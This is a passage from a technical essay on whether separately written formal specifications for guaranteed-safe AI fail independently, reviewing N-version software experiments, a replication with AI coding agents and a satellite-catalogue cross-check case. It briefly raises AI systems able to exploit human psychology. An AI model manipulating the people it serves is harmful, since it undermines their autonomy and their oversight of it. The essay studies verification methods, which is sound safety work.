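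A second exchange in the same thread gives a reason why separate authors might leave out the same things. Omohundro had cited the 2024 collapse of Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge, which a container ship hit after losing power, as the kind of disaster that guaranteed designs could prevent. A commenter asked how one would prove that a ship won't lose power. The proof is impossible at the level of basic physics and trivial at the level of a circuit diagram, because power sources on circuit diagrams never fail. Engineers settle on some level in between. The commenter called these levels "schelling points", a term from game theory for choices that people converge on without talking to each other, and asked what happens if the real threats fall outside them. This is a serious worry for author redundancy, because three teams that never spoke could all choose the same conventional level of detail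 and miss whatever lies below it.

The first of Ammann's two replies is to specify less. A guaranteed-safe system needs a cautious boundary around the states it may enter, not a specification of everything people value. A separate specification can cover how well it performs. In some designs, the verifier only has to show that a simpler backup controller could still bring the system back to safety. On the grid, the backup might be the operators' old dispatch program. Author redundancy suits these narrower tasks because two teams are more likely to be writing about the same thing. But somebody must still define the unsafe states that the backup has to avoid, and all the teams may leave out the same ones.

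Her second reply is that AI tools can look for gaps in a draft by generating surprising consequences of it. In 2024, Dickson expected AI to help much more with proofs than with modelling and specification. The dialysis experiment shows that AI models can now do some of the modelling and specification work, at least when a written list of requirements exists. If anything, such tools weaken the case for extra authors, because a single team could use a good one to find the overload at 12:29. A tool that searches only the world model can't find a hazard that the world model leaves out. A general-purpose AI model might suggest one from its wider reading, and so might a human team with different training.

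### The grid and the chatbot

Ammann's most useful reply for author redundancy, and her largest concession, is that guaranteed-safe AI works best in domains that scientists understand well and that chaotic dynamics don't dominate. Her examples include electrical grids but not chatbots, because language is so open that specifying safety formally "seems intractable".

The argument from ignorance is much weaker for the grid, because power engineers know that storms cause several faults in quick succession and that lines cool more slowly on a hot, still afternoon. If all three teams leave out second faults, they have failed to use available knowledge, and a fourth team might remember it, especially if one of its members has run a control room during a storm. Knight and Leveson's objection still applies. The teams share the operators' sentence, the vocabulary and the ratings in the world model,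 so u is probably not zero, but its size has to be estimated from evidence.

Hatfield-Dodds was not satisfied with the concession, and complained that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but current or near-future AI to argue that it is important. Another commenter noted that Ammann wants the approach to cover AI systems able to exploit human psychology, and asked how anyone would specify that they must not do so. A third suggested treating people as safe from manipulation if they receive fewer than N bits of information from the AI system, but admitted that nobody knows a good value for N. Three teams might each propose a thousand just because it is a round number, in which case their agreement would be little evidence that the limit is safe.

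A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice would run into this trouble everywhere. Three separate teams could all write

**always ( not harmful(reply) )**

and a solver would confirm that their formulas are equivalent. They would have agreed on almost nothing, because the difficulty is all in the word "harmful", which the shared vocabulary supplies. Hatfield-Dodds's complaint about moving the problem fits this case exactly. To define the word, the world model would have to include the person reading the reply. The usual dose of a common painkiller is good advice for most people and dangerous for someone with liver disease who hasn't mentioned it. Dickson adds that a developer can't know where a reply will end up, and that even a true statement can mislead people out of context.

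The teams could instead define "harmful" themselves by listing kinds of advice to forbid. They would probably all include instructions for making poisons, because everyone has heard of that danger. The developers would learn very little about the unfamiliar items from agreement on the familiar ones. Disagreement would be more useful. If one team forbade all advice about doses and another allowed it, the developers would at least learn they hadn't decided what the rule means.

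## The view that separate authorship earns a limited credit

Researchers who study the reliability of redundant software mostly accept that separate authors' errors coincide, but they still expect a second author to help. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, concluded from experiments and theory that a system of several different programs should be substantially more reliable than a system of identical copies. But they also concluded that knowing the programs had separate authors hardly helps an assessor decide how reliable the finished system is, because the programs' failures won't be independent and the degree of dependence varies between systems.

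On this view, agreement between teams that write specifications separately deserves some credit, but less than it would if their errors were independent, and each project has to justify how much credit it claims. Similarly, Airbus uses diverse flight software in its A320, A330 and A340 as an extra reason for confidence, but the aircraft's airworthiness certification did not rely on it.

### Why separated teams err together

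Two NASA researchers, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), worked out the mathematics behind this position in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They asked how often programs would fail together if they had been written in complete separation. Their argument about programs and inputs applies equally well to specifications and situations.

Let x be a situation that the specification must cover, such as a fault at noon followed by another at 12:14. Let θ(x) be the chance of an error on x by a team picked at random from all the teams that might have done the job. Harder situations have a higher θ(x).

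For any one situation, separation works as people hope. Each team errs with probability θ(x), whatever the other team does, so two teams both err with probability θ(x)². But the project needs to know how often they will err across all the situations the grid may meet, weighted by how often each occurs. Write E[…] for that weighted average. One team errs at a rate of E[θ], and two teams err together at a rate of E[θ²]. The variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty varies between situations, is by definition E[θ²] − E[θ]². Rearranging gives

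**E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).**

If the two teams' failures were independent, they would err together at a rate of E[θ]², and the variance of θ is the excess over that rate. The variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every situation is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. Two teams that never communicate should therefore err together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

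Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins, each of which comes up tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. Someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins. Each comes up tails half the time overall, so if the results were independent, both would come up tails 25% of the time. They actually do so 26% of the time, the average of 16% under the first condition and 36% under the second. The coins don't affect each other, but they share a condition, just as two teams share a situation.

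Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of situations in the grid example are hard, such as a second fault soon after the first, and that half of all teams get them wrong (θ = 0.5). On the other 99%, only one team in 200 gets them wrong (θ = 0.005).

| Teams that all err on a situation | With these difficulties | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| One | about 1% | about 1% |
| Two | about 0.25% | about 0.01% |
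| Three | about 0.125% | about 0.0001% |

Two teams err together 25 times as often as they would if their errors were independent, and three teams more than a thousand times as often. If team A has erred on a situation, there is an even chance that the situation is a hard one, so team B's chance of erring on it rises from 1% to about 25%. If B has erred too, the situation is almost certainly hard, and team C's chance of erring is about 50%.

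The second team therefore prevents three-quarters of the errors that the first team would have let through. The third probably costs as much as the second but prevents only half of the few that remain, and each later team also halves the rate. It would take fourteen teams to reach the one-in-a-million rate that three teams would reach if their errors were independent.

Teams can find the same situations hard without any contact with each other. Salako and Strigini (2013) point out in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?* that developers who went to similar schools and use the same reference books may share "mental blind spots". In the model, a situation that power engineers commonly overlook has a high θ.

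A team's average error rate doesn't show how much a second team will add. Training that eliminated every error on the easy situations would halve a single team's rate, from 1% to 0.5%, but two teams would still err together on 0.25% of situations. Training that made the hard situations as easy as the rest would also halve the single team's rate, but two teams would err together on only 0.0025% of situations, a hundred times less often. This is one reason the credit has to be argued case by case. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, found that as programs improved, redundancy tended to become more valuable in one experiment's data and less valuable in another's.

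All these figures assume that the AI system must satisfy every specification. Majority voting does worse. In a situation where θ = 0.5, the majority is as likely to be wrong as right however many teams vote, so voting can't bring the error rate in the grid example below 0.5%. If θ were 0.6, adding teams would raise the error rate, because a larger majority vote would be wrong more often. Eckhardt and Lee also tried a milder distribution, in which no more than a tenth of programmers would get any given input wrong. Bringing the majority's failure rate below one in a billion still took 17 programs, whereas five would have been enough if the programs failed independently.

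### Teams with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that every team comes from the same pool, so a situation that is hard for one is equally hard for the others. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption. If team A uses one method and team B another, each method has its own difficulty function, θA or θB, and the teams err together at a rate of

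**E[θA θB] = E[θA] E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).**

The covariance replaces the variance. It is positive if the situations that are harder than usual for A also tend to be harder than usual for B. It is negative if they tend to be easier than usual for B, and the teams then err together less often than they would if their errors were independent.

The grid figures show how much this could matter. Each team again finds 1% of situations hard, but the hard situations may now differ between teams.

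| Share of A's hard situations that are also hard for B | Both teams err on |
|---|---|
| All | about 0.25% |
| Half | about 0.13% |
| One in ten | about 0.03% |
| None | about 0.0075% |

With no overlap in the situations they find hard, the teams share errors slightly less often than the 0.01% that independence predicts, but an overlap of only one in ten makes shared errors three times as common as predicted. To claim independence, a project would have to identify the hard situations and show that its teams had almost none in common.

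For the covariance to be negative, each author must be better than usual at the things the other finds difficult. This might be true of a former control-room operator and a logician. The operator knows from working through storms that faults come in clusters, but may write a formula that permits more than intended. The logician gets the formula right, but has never seen two lines fail within fifteen minutes. Two logicians from different universities would be separate authors, but they would not have complementary strengths of this kind.

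Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*, suggest having the teams use different methods of work. One team could start from "use cases", which are stories about how people will use the system, and the other from an engineering analysis that tries to cover the whole range of conditions. The use cases might be better at showing what the system should do, and the analysis at showing when it will have to do it. They warn that this is speculation, and report that experiments on combining people with different mental styles showed no benefit, whereas combining different techniques helped.

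*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) provides the best illustration of complementary weaknesses. It applied the same equations to people looking for faults, a task closer to checking a specification than to writing a program. Computer science students searched two simulated railway-signalling programs, each containing eight planted faults. Twenty-seven students read the code and 36 ran tests on it. The readers missed 70% of the faults that involved labels for a train's route, while the testers missed 29%. On the other faults, the readers missed 33% and the testers 55%.

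In one of the two programs, the covariance was negative. A reader and a tester working separately would together miss 17.9% of the faults on average, compared with 21.7% if their misses were independent. Two readers would miss 25.3%, and two testers 32.9%. In the other program, the covariance was slightly positive, and the mixed pair would miss 19.9% instead of the 19.4% that independence predicts. In both programs, a mixed pair would miss fewer faults than two readers or two testers, but it would do better than independence predicts in only one, so a study of either program alone would have given the wrong answer to that question for the other.

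Littlewood and colleagues accept that negative covariance is possible, but they see no way to justify assuming it in a real application. They claim only that any two teams or methods will differ somewhat in what they find difficult. On that view, Eckhardt and Lee's equation describes the most pessimistic case for teams of a given quality, and real teams should do a little better, though not necessarily as well as they would if their failures were independent.

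### When a second method is sure to help

Although the size of the benefit is hard to predict, mathematics can settle some choices between ways of running a project. One result needs only the fact that a square can't be negative. The average of (θA − θB)² is therefore at least zero, and multiplying it out gives

**E[θA θB] ≤ ½ (E[θA²] + E[θB²]).**

The left side is the rate of shared errors for one team of each kind. The right side is the average of the rates for two A teams and for two B teams. If a project has no reason to expect two A teams to do better or worse than two B teams, it should hire one of each. This holds even if many situations are hard for both methods. Littlewood and Miller extended the result to larger groups. With five teams and three equally good methods, for example, assigning two teams to method A, two to B and one to C is better than assigning three to A.

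The condition about equal quality matters because independence is of little use from a team that is often wrong. Suppose a second team of outsiders errs on 30% of situations and finds no situation harder than any other. Its errors would be statistically independent of the first team's, but the two teams would still err together on about 0.3% of situations, compared with 0.25% for two ordinary teams that have the same blind spots.

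The advice to mix methods also fails for majority voting. Take three kinds of awkward situation, each making up 1% of the total, and three methods, each of which overlooks two of the kinds:

- Method A overlooks second faults and planned disconnections.
- Method B overlooks planned disconnections and late overloads.
- Method C overlooks late overloads and second faults.

Three teams using method A would all be wrong about the same 2% of situations. With one team for each of the three methods, two teams would be wrong about each awkward situation, so the majority would be wrong about 3% of situations. But at least one team would be right about each situation, so an AI system that had to satisfy all three specifications would be safe in every situation. Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for allocating methods under majority voting without relying on conditions that nobody could verify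 in practice.

Both models assume that nothing during the project affects more than one team, but all the teams may receive the same memo from the operators or work to the same deadline. When Salako and Strigini added such shared influences to the equation, they found a further covariance, because an influence can make a situation harder for both teams at once. For example, a memo that discusses faults one at a time makes both teams more likely to forget second faults.

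They then proved that replacing one shared influence with two separate ones of the same kind can't increase the expected rate of shared errors, provided the teams work in the same way. The grid project could apply this by giving each team its own reviewer, chosen in the same way, instead of having one reviewer check all the teams' work. If the teams work differently, the result still holds for any influence that helps both or hinders both. A tight deadline is a plausible example, since rushed teams make more mistakes of every kind.

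This result doesn't justify cutting the teams off from useful information. Firing the shared reviewer would also remove an influence, but each team would then make more errors, and the teams could end up sharing more of them than before. Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 because separating the programmers would have restricted their conversations with the system engineers, which are an important way to catch mistakes in the requirements. The trade-off is sharper for specification writers, who find out what the rule is supposed to mean by talking to the operators. Salako and Strigini found no general rule for when such communication does more good than harm.

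Their theorems also only rank the options. A project manager can use them to choose two reviewers over one, but not to estimate whether the change would prevent half of the shared errors or one in a thousand.

### From programs to specifications

None of this mathematics is specific to writing programs. Littlewood and colleagues say that much the same equations describe how likely different people are to make the same mistakes when performing the same task. The system they understand best, a nuclear reactor with two protection programs, also resembles the safest form of author redundancy. Either program can shut the reactor down alone, just as either of two specifications can forbid an action.

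Specifications may be a better place for diversity than programs. Littlewood and Strigini recommend introducing diversity as early in a project as possible, because even well-run organisations have weaker defences against errors in the early stages. Several experiments with diverse programs found faults caused by omissions and ambiguities in the specification. But Littlewood and Strigini add that all the teams must still start from a common statement of what the system has to do. If the operators leave something important out of that statement and the teams accept it without question, every team will miss it (θ = 1).

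A reactor's protection system deals with emergencies that may be months apart, so each can count as a separate situation. The dispatch system controls the grid continuously, and one overload affects the next. For continuous control systems, Littlewood and colleagues recommend treating a long period of operation as a single unit. On the grid, that could mean counting a whole storm as one situation, which would at least keep the faults at noon and 12:14 together.

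Omissions fit into the equations, but they make the averages misleading. Suppose all the hard situations on the grid involve second faults, which half of all teams remember and half forget altogether. In one project out of eight, all three teams forget, and their specifications are wrong about the whole 1% of situations. In the other seven, at least one team remembers, and the three share almost no errors. The average is still about 0.125%, but no project has that rate. Littlewood and colleagues similarly warn that averages for programs can guide a decision about how to organise a project but don't support strong claims about a particular system. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, majority voting among three programs worked well on average, but some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs.

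Situations that nobody has listed cause a different problem. Every average in the models requires a set of possible situations and a probability for each. Knight and Leveson could run their programs on a million test cases, but a grid project would have to sample situations from its world model. If that model omits wildfire smoke, which can cause a line to short-circuit, smoke gets no weight in the average, even though every team would probably have overlooked it. The estimated error rate would be too low, and the sample wouldn't show by how much.

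The models also rely on somebody being able to tell when a team has made a mistake. Littlewood and colleagues say that, for a program, this typically takes a specification complete enough to judge every possible output. Knight and Leveson compared answers with those of an extra program that they presumed to be correct, and counted any difference as a failure. People who write specifications can only ask the operators, who would say at once that the rule should forbid the overload until 12:29.

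Other questions may have no answer yet. If a line trips, engineers reconnect it and it trips again a minute later, is that one fault or two? Two experienced operators might disagree, and until they agree neither team has made an error, so θ has no value for that situation. A project could leave such cases out and estimate its error rates from the situations on which the operators agree. But the operators have thought about most of those situations before, and the teams probably have too. The estimate would leave out many of the situations where the teams are most likely to both make errors.

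## How often separate authors make the same mistake

Eckhardt and Lee's equation explains why separate teams make mistakes in the same places, but it doesn't give the size of the effect. To count agreement between specifications as evidence of safety, a project needs to know how likely a second team is to make a mistake where the first already has. Most of the evidence comes from programs rather than specifications, and the best-known experiment is Knight and Leveson's.

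### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Knight and Leveson gave 27 students at two universities the same specification for a program called Launch Interceptor. The program receives 2 to 100 points from a radar, checks 15 geometric conditions and determines whether to launch an interceptor. Each student wrote it in Pascal, without contact with the others.

Each student's program first had to pass 200 random tests. The tests were different for each program, because a common set would have tended to remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on the same million inputs and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 output bits differed from the reference program's.

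Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the blog The Shape of Code, recalculates that if the programs had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed on the same input about 127 times. This actually happened 1,255 times. Usually two or three programs failed together, but on two inputs eight did. The gap is too large to be due to chance, so Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently.

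In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (1990), Brilliant, Knight and Leveson traced the failures to the mistakes that caused them. Sometimes several programmers had made equivalent logical errors, because parts of the problem were harder than others. In other cases, apparently unrelated errors caused failures on the same inputs, which were special cases that were hard to handle in several parts of the solution. By Bishop's count, no single fault appeared in more than four programs, so the inputs that made eight programs fail must have triggered at least two different faults. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson thought that minor changes to the programmers' working environment would have made little difference.

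Bishop describes another cause, which doesn't involve anyone's blind spots. Some parts of a calculation matter only under certain conditions, and errors in them stay hidden the rest of the time. In the grid formula "overloaded(ℓ) → once≤15 fault", the part after the arrow matters only while the line is overloaded. Suppose the line is overloaded at one moment in 100, and teams A and B have made unrelated mistakes after the arrow, each of which gives a wrong answer one time in ten. Each formula is then visibly wrong at one moment in 1,000. If these failures were independent, both formulas would be wrong at one moment in a million. They are actually both wrong at one moment in 10,000, a hundred times as often, because an overload exposes both mistakes at once.

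The Launch Interceptor problem is full of such conditions. Bishop estimates that they could multiply coincident failures by ten or a hundred, and suggests that the problem may be close to a worst case for this effect. Some of the tenfold excess that Knight and Leveson found may therefore come from the problem they chose. The excess also depends on which situations a project counts. If the grid project counted only the moments when a line is overloaded, the hundredfold excess in the example would disappear, although both formulas would be just as wrong.

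### The same experiment with AI agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing and running code. It used five agents and 23 models, and each model tried to write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 attempts. Every agent received the original specification word for word, along with 15 worked examples. Forty-eight programs passed the 200 tests. Of the other 21 attempts, 12 didn't produce the required program, and the rest crashed or gave a wrong answer.

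In the million-input test, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. If failures were independent, two or more programs would be expected to fail together on 115.36 inputs. They did so on 429, which is 3.7 times as many. Comparing this ratio with the students' tenfold excess is misleading, partly because one very bad program, which failed on 10,469 inputs, accounts for about three-quarters of the expected coincidences. The count of 429 also treats an input on which many programs fail the same as one on which only two fail. The published totals imply that 18 programs all failed on the same 419 inputs. Among the 13 Pascal programs alone, fewer than three coincidences would be expected under independence, and there were 419.

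Most of the faulty programs got the same piece of geometry wrong. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents computed the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. If the points lie almost in a line, the first circle is much larger than the second.

The paper's introduction attributes most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but its own analysis of the faults doesn't support that. The specification stated the circle condition correctly, and the agents used the wrong formula. According to the analysis, ambiguity was the cause in only two of the 15 conditions, both of which compare an angle with a threshold. In exact arithmetic, a programmer can measure the angle from either side and get the same answer. But the specification also requires the program to ignore tiny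 differences between numbers, so the two methods sometimes give different answers.

Changing the language or the agent helped only a little. Among pairs of programs that each failed at least once, 63% of those in the same language failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of those in different languages. The figure was 65% for pairs from the same agent and 55% for pairs from different agents. Different agents usually meant models from different companies, so this is discouraging for anyone hoping to get independent drafts by using several suppliers. Ron and his co-authors didn't break the results down by individual model.

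They are still enthusiastic about majority voting. Across all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a group, and 11,844 groups had no failures. If the programs had failed independently, the average would have fallen to about 0.3. Voting helped mainly by removing the worst failures. The worst group failed on 419 inputs, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. Voting couldn't remove the geometry mistake from any group in which two of the three programs contained it.

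For a project whose AI system must satisfy every specification, the closest equivalent is the number of inputs on which all members of a group fail. The published counts from both experiments give these averages:

| Failures per million inputs | Knight and Leveson (students) | Ron and colleagues (AI agents) |
|---|---|---|
| One program | about 700 | about 390 |
| Both programs in a pair | about 13 | about 57 |
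| All three in a group | about 1 | about 20 |

When one student's program failed, a second student's program also failed about 2% of the time, compared with about 15% for the AI agents' programs. The agents' programs were more reliable than the students', but adding a second one helped much less because so many of their failures came from one shared mistake.

The results are more encouraging for finding errors through disagreement. Suppose a project picked three of the 48 programs at random and could compare them on every input, as a solver compares formulas. All three would share the 419 failures in about one group in 21. The comparison would reveal a disagreement in 94% of the groups where at least one program had those failures.

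The 15% may not hold for language models in general, because it depends heavily on a single mistake in a single problem, and Ron's team ran each combination of agent, model and language only once. None of the 11 Codex programs that passed the initial tests failed afterwards, so some models may already avoid the circle mistake. Drafting specifications is also a different task, because a model that formalises the grid rule has to decide what the operators meant by "a fault", whereas the agents had exact instructions and misapplied them. Hall and Eiers' work on the dialysis machine is closer to drafting specifications, but they didn't measure how often two translations made the same mistake.

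### Errors that begin in the requirements

The main limit of both experiments is that Knight and Leveson's students and the AI agents all worked from the same specification. In author redundancy, each author writes a separate specification from the operators' request. The experiments therefore showed how often separate authors make mistakes when carrying out a precise instruction. That is good evidence about slips in notation and hard special cases, but weaker evidence about misread intent and omitted cases.

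Knight and Leveson denied that their specification had caused the coincident failures. They had it reviewed independently and drew on experience from an earlier experiment with the same problem. The Shape of Code post notes that people often suspect that a shared specification causes shared mistakes, but its author knew of no published study that had tested this.

Other experiments at least show that errors of this kind are hard to remove. Three teams at KFK, a German nuclear research centre, wrote programs to shut down a reactor. Bishop reports that only 12 of the 104 faults came from the specification. By the end of acceptance testing, 10 of the 18 remaining faults were specification faults, so the tests had removed most of the coding faults but few of the specification faults.

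*Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* reports a similar pattern in 20 programs with 61 distinct faults. Seven of the faults appeared in more than one program, and the most common one appeared in 14. Most of the shared faults were trivial, and ordinary testing would have caught them. Only two were difficult, and both were caused by ambiguities in the specification.

Careful management seems to reduce these errors. In Avizienis's six-language experiment at UCLA, only two of 93 faults were shared faults caused by the specification. One resulted from illegible text and the other from a team's failure to act on a correction. A later experiment by the University of Iowa and Rockwell tightened the procedure, and no specification faults remained after acceptance testing. In both experiments, a coordinator answered the teams' questions and sent every correction to all of them. The quality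 of the specification's first draft also mattered. Each team in the Iowa experiment asked 11 questions on average, compared with 150 in an earlier NASA experiment, where the coordinator had trouble keeping up.

Several authors can fill a gap in a specification in the same wrong way. Hickey (2026), in *Jas*, describes using AI to build five versions of a drawing program from one specification. In three of the four full versions, turning the black ink up to 100% reset the other inks to zero, so turning it back down didn't restore the user's colour. The fourth kept the settings. Hickey decided that the fourth was right and changed the specification, but a majority vote would have chosen the behaviour he rejected. He found that most gaps of this kind appeared as soon as he could compare a second version with the first, and that versions after the third revealed few new ones.

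Bishop's figures on comparison testing also suggest that investigating every disagreement between programs finds more faults than settling disagreements by vote. When researchers compared three reactor programs and investigated every difference, they found 31 of 33 faults. In two other experiments, researchers counted a fault as found only if a majority of the programs had outvoted it, and they found 18 of 27 faults in one and 123 of 270 in the other. Bishop thinks the difference in procedure may partly explain the gap. The programs in the first experiment also benefited from repeated testing, since fixing one fault can expose another.

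### Experiments with more than one specification

Only a few experiments have used more than one specification. Ramamoorthy's group came closest to using redundant authors. *Application of a Methodology for the Development and Validation of Reliable Process* (Ramamoorthy, Mok and colleagues, 1981) describes two formal specifications of a nuclear power plant's safety software, produced by separate efforts. The group compared them by symbolic execution, which follows a description's possible behaviours using symbols in place of particular numbers. Kelly and Avizienis obtained 18 programs from three specifications for an airport scheduling program, one in the formal language OBJ, one in a semi-formal notation and one in English. But *Software fault tolerance* explains that the same people derived all three specifications together. *An Empirical Investigation of the Effect of Formal Specifications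 on Program Diversity* (McVittie, Yamamoto and Kelly, 1992) studied nine versions of a communication protocol to see how the specification language affects the resulting programs. These experiments were mostly about getting better or more varied programs, and none of them provides an error rate for separate specification authors.

The German study *LEX*, by Heckler, Hettler and colleagues, shows the benefit of a second specification most directly. The aim was to specify a scanner, a program that splits text into pieces according to a set of patterns. A team in Munich wrote an abstract specification of what the result must satisfy, and a team in Saarbrücken wrote one that a computer could run. A group in Karlsruhe tried to prove that the second was consistent with the first, and the attempt exposed conceptual errors in both.

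Heckler's group argue that two such specifications are unlikely to contain exactly the same errors, because one team thinks in axioms and the other in algorithms. This is plausible, but they didn't measure it. The Saarbrücken team also worked from the Munich specification, so it could have inherited a misunderstanding. Both teams could consult textbooks that describe scanners in detail and try out an existing program when in doubt, so neither had to guess what a client wanted. A team writing a grid specification would have nothing comparable to consult.

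The most useful numbers come from a reactor protection project of the 1980s. In *PODS*, Bishop, Esp and colleagues (1986) had three teams, in England, Norway and Finland, develop programs to the same requirement and then tested the programs against one another. The project used two different specifications. Bishop's later review reports that the comparison found seven faults, all from omissions and ambiguities in the requirements, and no design mistakes. Five faults occurred in only one program, and two occurred in two.

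By those counts, when one team misunderstood a point, any other given team misunderstood it in the same way about 22% of the time. Seven faults are far too few for a precise estimate. The figure is also probably too low, because comparing the programs could not reveal a fault that all three contained. Later work found such a fault in the final versions, which were supposed to be perfect. An incorrect acceptance test had caused it.

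The follow-up work also found faults that almost never coincided. When a certain function failed in one program, it always gave a 1 where the answer should have been 0. The corresponding function in another program always failed the other way, so the two were never wrong at the same time. Similarly, if one grid team's mistakes always permitted too much and another's always forbade too much, the two teams would never both permit the same unsafe overload. But two teams that both worried about power cuts might both permit too much.

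Bishop wasn't convinced that diverse specifications were worth using routinely. Formal notation reduced omissions and ambiguities, but he was unsure whether a second specification would reduce shared mistakes, and he worried the two might not be equivalent. That second worry matters less for author redundancy, where the point of comparing specifications is to find such differences before the system runs.

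### A range for specification authors

The experiments can be compared by expressing each result as the chance that a second author errs where the first did. For two of them, Bishop reports only how much less often groups of three programs failed than single programs. In NASA's experiment with 20 inertial guidance programs, the average group of three failed a quarter as often as a single program. In the Iowa and Rockwell experiment, it failed about a thirteenth as often after the first acceptance test. If a group fails whenever two of its members do, each figure gives an upper and a lower limit on how often a pair fails together.

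| Experiment | Chance that a second author also errs |
|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson, student programs | about 2% |
| Iowa and Rockwell, flight control | 3% to 8% |
| NASA, inertial guidance | 8% to 25% |
| Ron and colleagues, AI agents | about 15% |
| PODS, misunderstood requirements | about 22%, probably more |

The first four rows describe failures on particular inputs and the last describes faults, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. They still rule out the optimistic calculation. The average program in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed on 0.07% of inputs, so if failures were independent, the chance that a second program would fail on an input where the first had failed would be below 0.1%, and even the lowest figure in the table is more than 20 times that.

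The upper part of the range is the better guide to how often specification authors make the same mistake. The lowest figure comes from students implementing a carefully reviewed specification, while the PODS faults came from gaps and ambiguities like those in the operators' sentence about fifteen minutes. The invented grid figures also gave a chance of about one in four in Eckhardt and Lee's model, so they were not unduly pessimistic. None of these experiments shows how often all the teams lack a fact they need.

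In the missing study, perhaps twenty teams, some human and some AI, would separately formalise the same set of rules, with the same intent and a common vocabulary. People who know what each rule is for would then judge many concrete cases, including cases on which all the drafts agreed. If the study left those out, it would repeat the weakness of PODS and miss every error that all the teams share. Some teams would get only the written rules, while others could also question the operators. Comparing the two groups would show how many shared errors come from the wording. Hall and Eiers' 64 dialysis requirements would be a reasonable set to start with. AI can now draft specifications for them with little effort, so most of the work would fall to engineers who know how a dialysis machine should behave.

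## How much independence a project can claim

A grid project can't learn from the software experiments how often its own three teams will make the same mistake. Three specifications are too few to measure an error rate, so the project has to base any claim of independence on how the teams worked and what they had in common.

Nuclear regulators have experience with such arguments because some reactors have two protection systems with different software. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026) sets out positions shared by regulators and their technical advisers in nine countries. It calls total independence "extremely hard (usually impossible) to demonstrate" and accepts safety arguments that tolerate some dependence. But the argument must specifically justify anything the two systems share, such as a compiler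 or a testing method. A grid project could likewise start by listing what its teams shared, because proof that they never spoke would be weak evidence of independence.

### Seven counts that agreed

Two computations can look independent and still share a fault. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (Rovai, 2026) describes a project that compared two public catalogues of objects in Earth orbit, one from CelesTrak and the General Catalog of Artificial Space Objects (GCAT). Neither catalogue is authoritative, so the project published counts of their disagreements and gaps.

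As a safeguard, its software computed each of seven counts twice and would have reported a failure if any pair had differed. One program, written in Python, worked from the catalogue files. The other used a different language to query a database of more than two million facts built from those files. On the run that produced the published figures, the software printed "ALL CROSS-CHECKS AGREE", but three of the seven counts were wrong.

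The worst error was in the number of objects that one catalogue listed as still in orbit and the other as gone. Both programs gave 932, but the best later figure is 220.

The project had misunderstood GCAT's status codes. It had a list of codes that meant an object was gone, and it treated every other code as "still in orbit". But a GCAT code records the event that ended one phase of an object's flight, which may not show where the object is now. GCAT's record of the Gemini 8 spacecraft ends with its docking with another vehicle, while CelesTrak lists its landing. Both records are correct, but the project counted them as a contradiction. Docking and attachment accounted for 500 of the 932 contradictions.

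Both programs depended on the same list, because the Python program and the script that built the database each imported it. The programs would therefore have agreed about every status code, whatever the list contained. Rovai points out that this is worse than ordinary N-version programming, in which teams can at least read a shared specification differently.

The other two errors were smaller. The project reported 900 objects as missing from GCAT, but 278 of them were in a file that it had never downloaded. It also reported that CelesTrak had failed to disclose the loss of tracking for 1,104 objects, but CelesTrak had disclosed ten of them. In a third check, a validation tool found 3,564 problems, exactly the sum of six of the seven counts. The totals had to match because the tool was finding the same items in the same database, so the match did not independently confirm the results.

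After reading GCAT's definitions, Rovai corrected the number of disagreements from 932 to 261, but that was also wrong. Rovai had treated every object that exploded or collided as destroyed, although some satellites survive collisions and GCAT continues the history of an exploded one as a piece of debris. This later history was in another file that the project hadn't used. It showed that 42 of the 261 disagreements were spurious and that one real disagreement was missing, which gives 220. That number may not be final either, since a different GCAT file gives 219.

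Rovai had built three new checks after finding the first error, but none of them caught the second. One required every code to have an assigned meaning, so the codes for explosions and collisions passed even though their assigned meaning was wrong. Another compared the files the project had used with a list of GCAT's main files, but the list omitted the file that mattered. The third put the suspicious objects in a table, but Rovai read the table as confirmation. A line-by-line reading of GCAT's definitions finally exposed the mistake.

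This is a single case and gives no failure rate, but the misunderstanding behind it is old. In *Software fault tolerance*, Avizienis quotes an 1837 manuscript by the computing pioneer Charles Babbage, who proposed computing a complicated formula arranged in two different ways. If the same constants went into each and the results agreed, Babbage wrote, "we may then be quite secure of the accuracy of them all". The comparison is a good test of the arithmetic, but it can't reveal a wrong constant because both computations use the same ones.

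### Asking AI models for an independent check

Rovai then tested whether AI models would do better if someone asked them for an independent second computation. The models were Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each received the original faulty code and one of five requests:

- write a second computation of the count;
- write an "independent" one;
- write one without sharing any code with the first;
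- write an "independent" one, with GCAT's definitions of the codes supplied;
- write one without sharing code, with the definitions supplied.

Each model answered each request five times, for 75 programs in all. The models had no tools and couldn't look anything up.

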